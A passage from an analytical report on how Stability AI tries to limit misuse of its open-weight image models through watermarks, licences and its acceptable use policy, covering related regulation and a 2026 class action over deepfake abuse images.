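Stable Signature would go further by retraining the decoder, the part of an image model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture comes out with a watermark. The watermarking would be built into the model's weights. A skilled user could remove it with more training, but most people would probably leave it alone, much as Kamachee and colleagues expect training-data filters to stop casual users but not determined ones.

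Other companies that signed the Thorn principles report a mix of methods. Google requires a robust labelling method such as SynthID in its applications that generate images, video or sound. Meta used metadata and both visible and invisible watermarks on Imagine, its first photorealistic image product. OpenAI adds C2PA data to everything it generates and has internal tools to recognise its own images. Thorn told Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI that they had not yet checked whether their labels would withstand deliberate removal. Stability AI's C2PA labels have the same weakness.

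This weakness matters because Stability AI says on its child safety page that the labels are meant to help police tell photographs of real children in danger from generated images. Reliable labels would help with this as the number of generated images grows. But the offenders Thorn describes use downloaded models, whose images have no label from Stability AI.

The law now requires some of this labelling. According to *Watermarking* (2026), the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market. The marks must be as robust as technically feasible, and Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that metadata alone meets that standard. On their reading, the duty applies to finished systems such as apps, including open-source ones, but not to a model on its own. A business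 that builds an app on downloaded Stable Diffusion weights would then have to add the mark itself. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that California's AI Transparency Act also requires machine-readable disclosure. It applies to systems with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026.

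## Releasing the weights under a licence that forbids misuse

Stability AI cannot filter or label what people make with a downloaded model, so it relies on a licence to limit what they may do. It accepts this loss of control because, it argues, open release has benefits that a hosted service cannot offer.

### The case for open release

On its Safety page, Stability AI names one benefit of open release, which is that researchers and authorities can examine a model for themselves. In its January 2024 submission to eSafety, the Australian regulator, the company added that open release promotes competition, since small developers can build on a free model instead of training their own. In *Select a license*, it offers businesses that run the models themselves "full control over your data". A film studio, for example, could edit unreleased footage without sending it to another company.

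The company told eSafety that developers had downloaded its models more than 100 million times. It also cited an outside estimate that Stable Diffusion accounted for up to 80% of AI-generated images. These figures support the competition argument, but they also suggest that much of the models' use was invisible to the company.

Stability AI's releases only partly support the inspection argument. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry, last updated in September 2025, people can download the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large if they give contact details and accept the licence. The index also lists a peer-reviewed paper and code for running the model, but it found no training code or information about the hardware. It notes that Stable Diffusion was originally trained on LAION-5B, but calls the language used about the training data "not very clear".

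An outsider with the weights can run thousands of prompts, retrain the model and see what it produces, or check its pictures for a watermark, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. But the weights come with no record of which pictures the model learned from or how strictly the company filtered them. The most important outside discovery about Stable Diffusion, the abuse images in LAION-5B, came from a public list of training data. Researchers would need a similar list for version 3.5 to repeat that investigation.

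The competition argument has limits too. Under the current licence, nobody may use the models or their output to create or improve a rival "foundational generative AI model". A business with more than $1 million in annual revenue needs a separate licence for commercial use, and Stability AI can refuse to grant one. The company says on its licensing page that turning such customers away would not fit its goals.

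### From OpenRAIL to the Community License

Copying and changing someone else's software normally requires permission. A licence gives that permission on certain conditions, and a user who breaks the conditions loses the permission. Stable Diffusion first came with the Open Responsible AI License (OpenRAIL), which Stability AI told eSafety forbids "a range of unlawful or misleading uses". In its 2023 statements, the company called this an "ethical use license".

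Stability AI's newer models have a different licence. After users complained about the commercial terms of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the company acknowledged the "confusion and concern" in its *License Update* and announced a replacement. The new Community License, dated 5 July 2024, is mostly about money and attribution (Stability AI, 2024). Research, hobby and small-business use are free. Commercial users must register, and anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and display the words "Powered by Stability AI".

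The licence requires users to follow a separate Acceptable Use Policy, which contains the rules on misuse. These rules apply to the model, customised versions of it and the pictures people make with it. If a user breaks them, Stability AI may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model and everything derived from it. The company promises in its announcement that it will not otherwise ask people to delete their pictures or customised models. Stability AI (2025) tied the non-commercial licence for its video model Stable Virtual Camera to the same policy.

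The current terms can therefore still fairly be described as an "ethical use license", although they are now written differently. The practical difference is that Stability AI can change what a downloader may do with a model long after the download, because the Community License refers to the policy "as may be updated from time to time".

The change of licence also did not apply to the older models. Stability AI's *Core Models* (2025) lists the models that the Community License covers, including Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and the fast "Turbo" version of XL. Versions 1.5 and 2 and the standard XL model are not on the list and keep their own licences. The Safety page accurately describes its commitment as covering only the company's "most capable models", but the models it leaves out include the two generations that people have used most for sexual content.

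### The ban on explicit content

Stability AI used its power to change the rules when a new version of the policy took effect on 31 July 2025. The best available comparison is a May 2024 copy of an older text that Stability AI attached to a Japanese model's licence. The text itself is undated, and the company may have revised it again before July 2025.

| Subject | Older text (copy of May 2024) | Policy of 31 July 2025 |
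|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No general ban; forbids sexual violence and exploitation | Forbids content relating to sexual intercourse or sexual acts, and intimate images made without consent |
| Children | Forbids child exploitative content | Also names grooming, sextortion and "suggestive depictions of minors" |
| Safeguards | No rule against bypassing them | Forbids intentionally bypassing them |
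| Judging people | Forbids fully automated decisions with legal effects | Forbids social scoring, predicting crime from profiling alone, and most emotion recognition at work or school |
| Critical systems | Forbids use in nuclear plants, air traffic control and life support | No specific rule |
| Politics | Forbids large-scale political advertising and influence campaigns | Forbids content that may disrupt democratic or judicial processes |

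The ban on sexual content is the biggest change for an image model. Read literally, it covers an illustration for a sex education book as well as pornography. The rule on safeguards also matters for downloaded models, because Stability AI explicitly applies the policy to people who host the weights themselves. Switching off a filter that came with the software would probably now break the rules, even for someone who made only harmless pictures.

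A newer version seems to have replaced this one. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded a version dated 30 September 2026. The passages it quotes, including those on abuse material, hateful content and facial recognition, match the 2025 wording, but they do not include the rule on sexual content.

### What the company can enforce

Stability AI writes that it may suspend or end a user's access to its products and services if it learns of a violation. This has little effect on people who run downloaded models, because the company cannot see what they do and they have no account to lose. If it identifies an offender, it can demand that they delete the model, but it cannot check whether they did.

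It is also hard to tell how often the company tries to enforce its licence, because its transparency report gives no count of licences it has ended. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in the most recent survey, from 2023, published their lists of forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

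A licence works better against a business, which has a name, an address and something to lose. Civitai showed this in July 2025. Two days before the new policy took effect, it announced the following changes in Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025):

- It would withdraw the models under the Community License from its own image generator, along with 563 customised versions and other resources based on them.
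- It would remove every sexually explicit or otherwise restricted picture made with those models, fewer than 6,000 in all.
- It would not allow new ones.

Civitai did this "in order to remain compliant", apparently without a lawsuit. Editing a web page had changed what a large platform would host, which no filter inside a downloaded model could have done.

The ban changed little, however, because it mostly affected models that few people were using for sexual content. The new policy did not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL or the models derived from XL, so Civitai left them alone. Kamachee and colleagues counted about 56,000 customised models tagged NSFW for versions 1.x and XL. Civitai withdrew 563 resources from its generator, about 1% of that number, and not all of them were necessarily sexual. It noted that people had rarely used these resources, and it kept them available for download.

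Someone selling an app that undresses people in photographs has little reason to register with Stability AI or advertise that the app runs on the company's model. Stability AI could still send a legal demand to the app's maker, an app store or a hosting firm if it knew which model the app used and the licence for that model forbade the use.

### Who should be responsible

Stability AI's submission to eSafety is its fullest answer on who should prevent misuse of an open model. The regulator had proposed binding rules for online services, including AI image generators and websites that distribute models. Stability AI supported dividing the duties among developers, distributors and application providers according to what each can control. It wrote that developers can filter data, run tests and use further training to suppress unwanted behaviour. It also wrote that websites that distribute models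 can withdraw those with an "unacceptable and unmitigated risk of misuse" and watch for trends in what developers do.

The company warned that rules treating these participants as one would have "a chilling effect" on research and open innovation. It welcomed the fact that the draft focused on models supplied to businesses under a commercial agreement and did not impose the same duties on models released for research, collaboration or experimentation. It also asked for more allowance for small firms, arguing that an independent app developer cannot afford the same compliance work as Google or Meta.

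Some of Stability AI's objections were about the draft's wording, which covered, for example, material that "indirectly" encourages terrorism, and images of drug misuse that offend generally accepted standards of decency. The company argued that no company could reliably identify such content on a large scale. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material, which the law defines much more clearly.

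The proposed division works when the application provider is a responsible company, but works badly when the provider is causing the harm. The maker of a "nudify" app will not block requests to undress people, and someone running the model at home is developer, provider and user. In these cases, only the original developer, before release, and the websites that distribute the weights might prevent the harm. Stability AI accepts that both have duties, but it describes the developer's as things that developers "can" do.

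Common Sense Media holds the developer responsible for more. Its assessment, *Stable Diffusion*, criticises the company for releasing the model in a way that lets anyone remove the protections or go back to an older version. The reviewers tested the product and report that it sexualised women even when they asked for pictures of women at work, and that it produced racial and gender stereotypes when they told it not to. They do not say how many pictures they made or how often these problems appeared.

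The assessment does not specify which version the reviewers tested. It describes DreamStudio and a July 2023 update, and its most recent source is from November 2023. XL was released in July 2023, so the reviewers probably tested XL or something close to it, and their results provide little evidence about version 3.5. They write that the July update aimed to prevent some of the most objectionable content, but Kamachee and colleagues believe Stability AI resumed training on sexual content for XL. Plaintiffs in California have now brought that disagreement to court.

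### The class action in California

On 16 March 2026, three people from Tennessee sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) from Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, calls them Jane Does 1, 2 and 3 and describes two as minors. Someone had turned real photographs of the plaintiffs into sexual abuse images. Lieff Cabraser (2026) blamed Grok, including its use in apps that other companies had built under licence from xAI.

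The plaintiffs amended the complaint on 7 July, according to MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026). Two more women joined with claims about Grok, and Stability AI became a defendant. The claims against Stability AI come from the original three plaintiffs. They now allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report.

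The complaint makes two main accusations against Stability AI. The first, reported in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, is that the company released the original Stable Diffusion with open weights despite knowing that the training data contained CSAM. The public evidence supports only part of this. Thiel showed that LAION-5B contained links to CSAM, but he published in December 2023, sixteen months after the model's release. The plaintiffs will need other evidence of what the company knew in August 2022.

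They also accuse Stability AI of strengthening its restrictions in version 2, seeing that users disliked the result, and removing the restrictions from its next release to win users back. "They knew exactly how to rein this behavior in," their lawyer Annika Martin told NPR, and "chose not to for profit". Version 2's stricter filter and its unpopularity are well documented. The evidence that the company then relaxed the filter is indirect, since Kamachee and colleagues inferred it from how people used XL. Evidence of the motive would have to come from inside the company. Its records of filter thresholds and its internal messages could settle both points, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways for outsiders to obtain them.

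The case also depends heavily on which model the app used. If it was version 1.5, the alleged change after version 2 could not have caused the harm, because 1.5 was already available, and Runway, not Stability AI, had released it. If it was XL, the accusation fits the facts much better, though the company could still argue that the app's maker would otherwise have used 1.5. If it was version 3 or 3.5, the Acceptable Use Policy also bound the maker. The plaintiffs will also have to show how much of the harm came from Stability AI's technology and how much from Grok, the only system they blamed in March.

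Lieff Cabraser lists three legal grounds:

- Masha's Law, a federal law that lets people sue over sexual exploitation they suffered as children.
- The Trafficking Victims Protection Act. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of benefiting from sex trafficking ventures.
- State law. NPR's report mentions negligence, defective product design and public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public as a whole.

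The negligence and design claims apply most naturally to an open-weight developer, because they concern choices that Stability AI made before anyone downloaded the model. The company's licence would give it little protection against these claims, because the plaintiffs never agreed to it. The licence makes users solely responsible for what they do with a model and requires them to cover Stability AI's losses from misuse. At most, the company could try to recover money from the app's maker, if the app used a model under the Community License.

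The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and a court order for stronger safeguards, though such an order could change only future releases. They also hope to represent everyone in the United States whose real childhood photographs were turned into sexually explicit content using Grok or an app built on Stability AI's models. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) calls the class action "proposed" because a judge must first approve the group.

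Stability AI rejected the accusation in a statement to NPR: "Any suggestion that safety is not a top priority for us is categorically wrong." It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked with other companies and civil society groups to strengthen them. NPR's report includes no specific answer from the company about version 2 or the app, and the company did not respond to CyberScoop. Web searches in early December 2026 found no ruling on the claims and no court filing by Stability AI, though the press does not report every filing.
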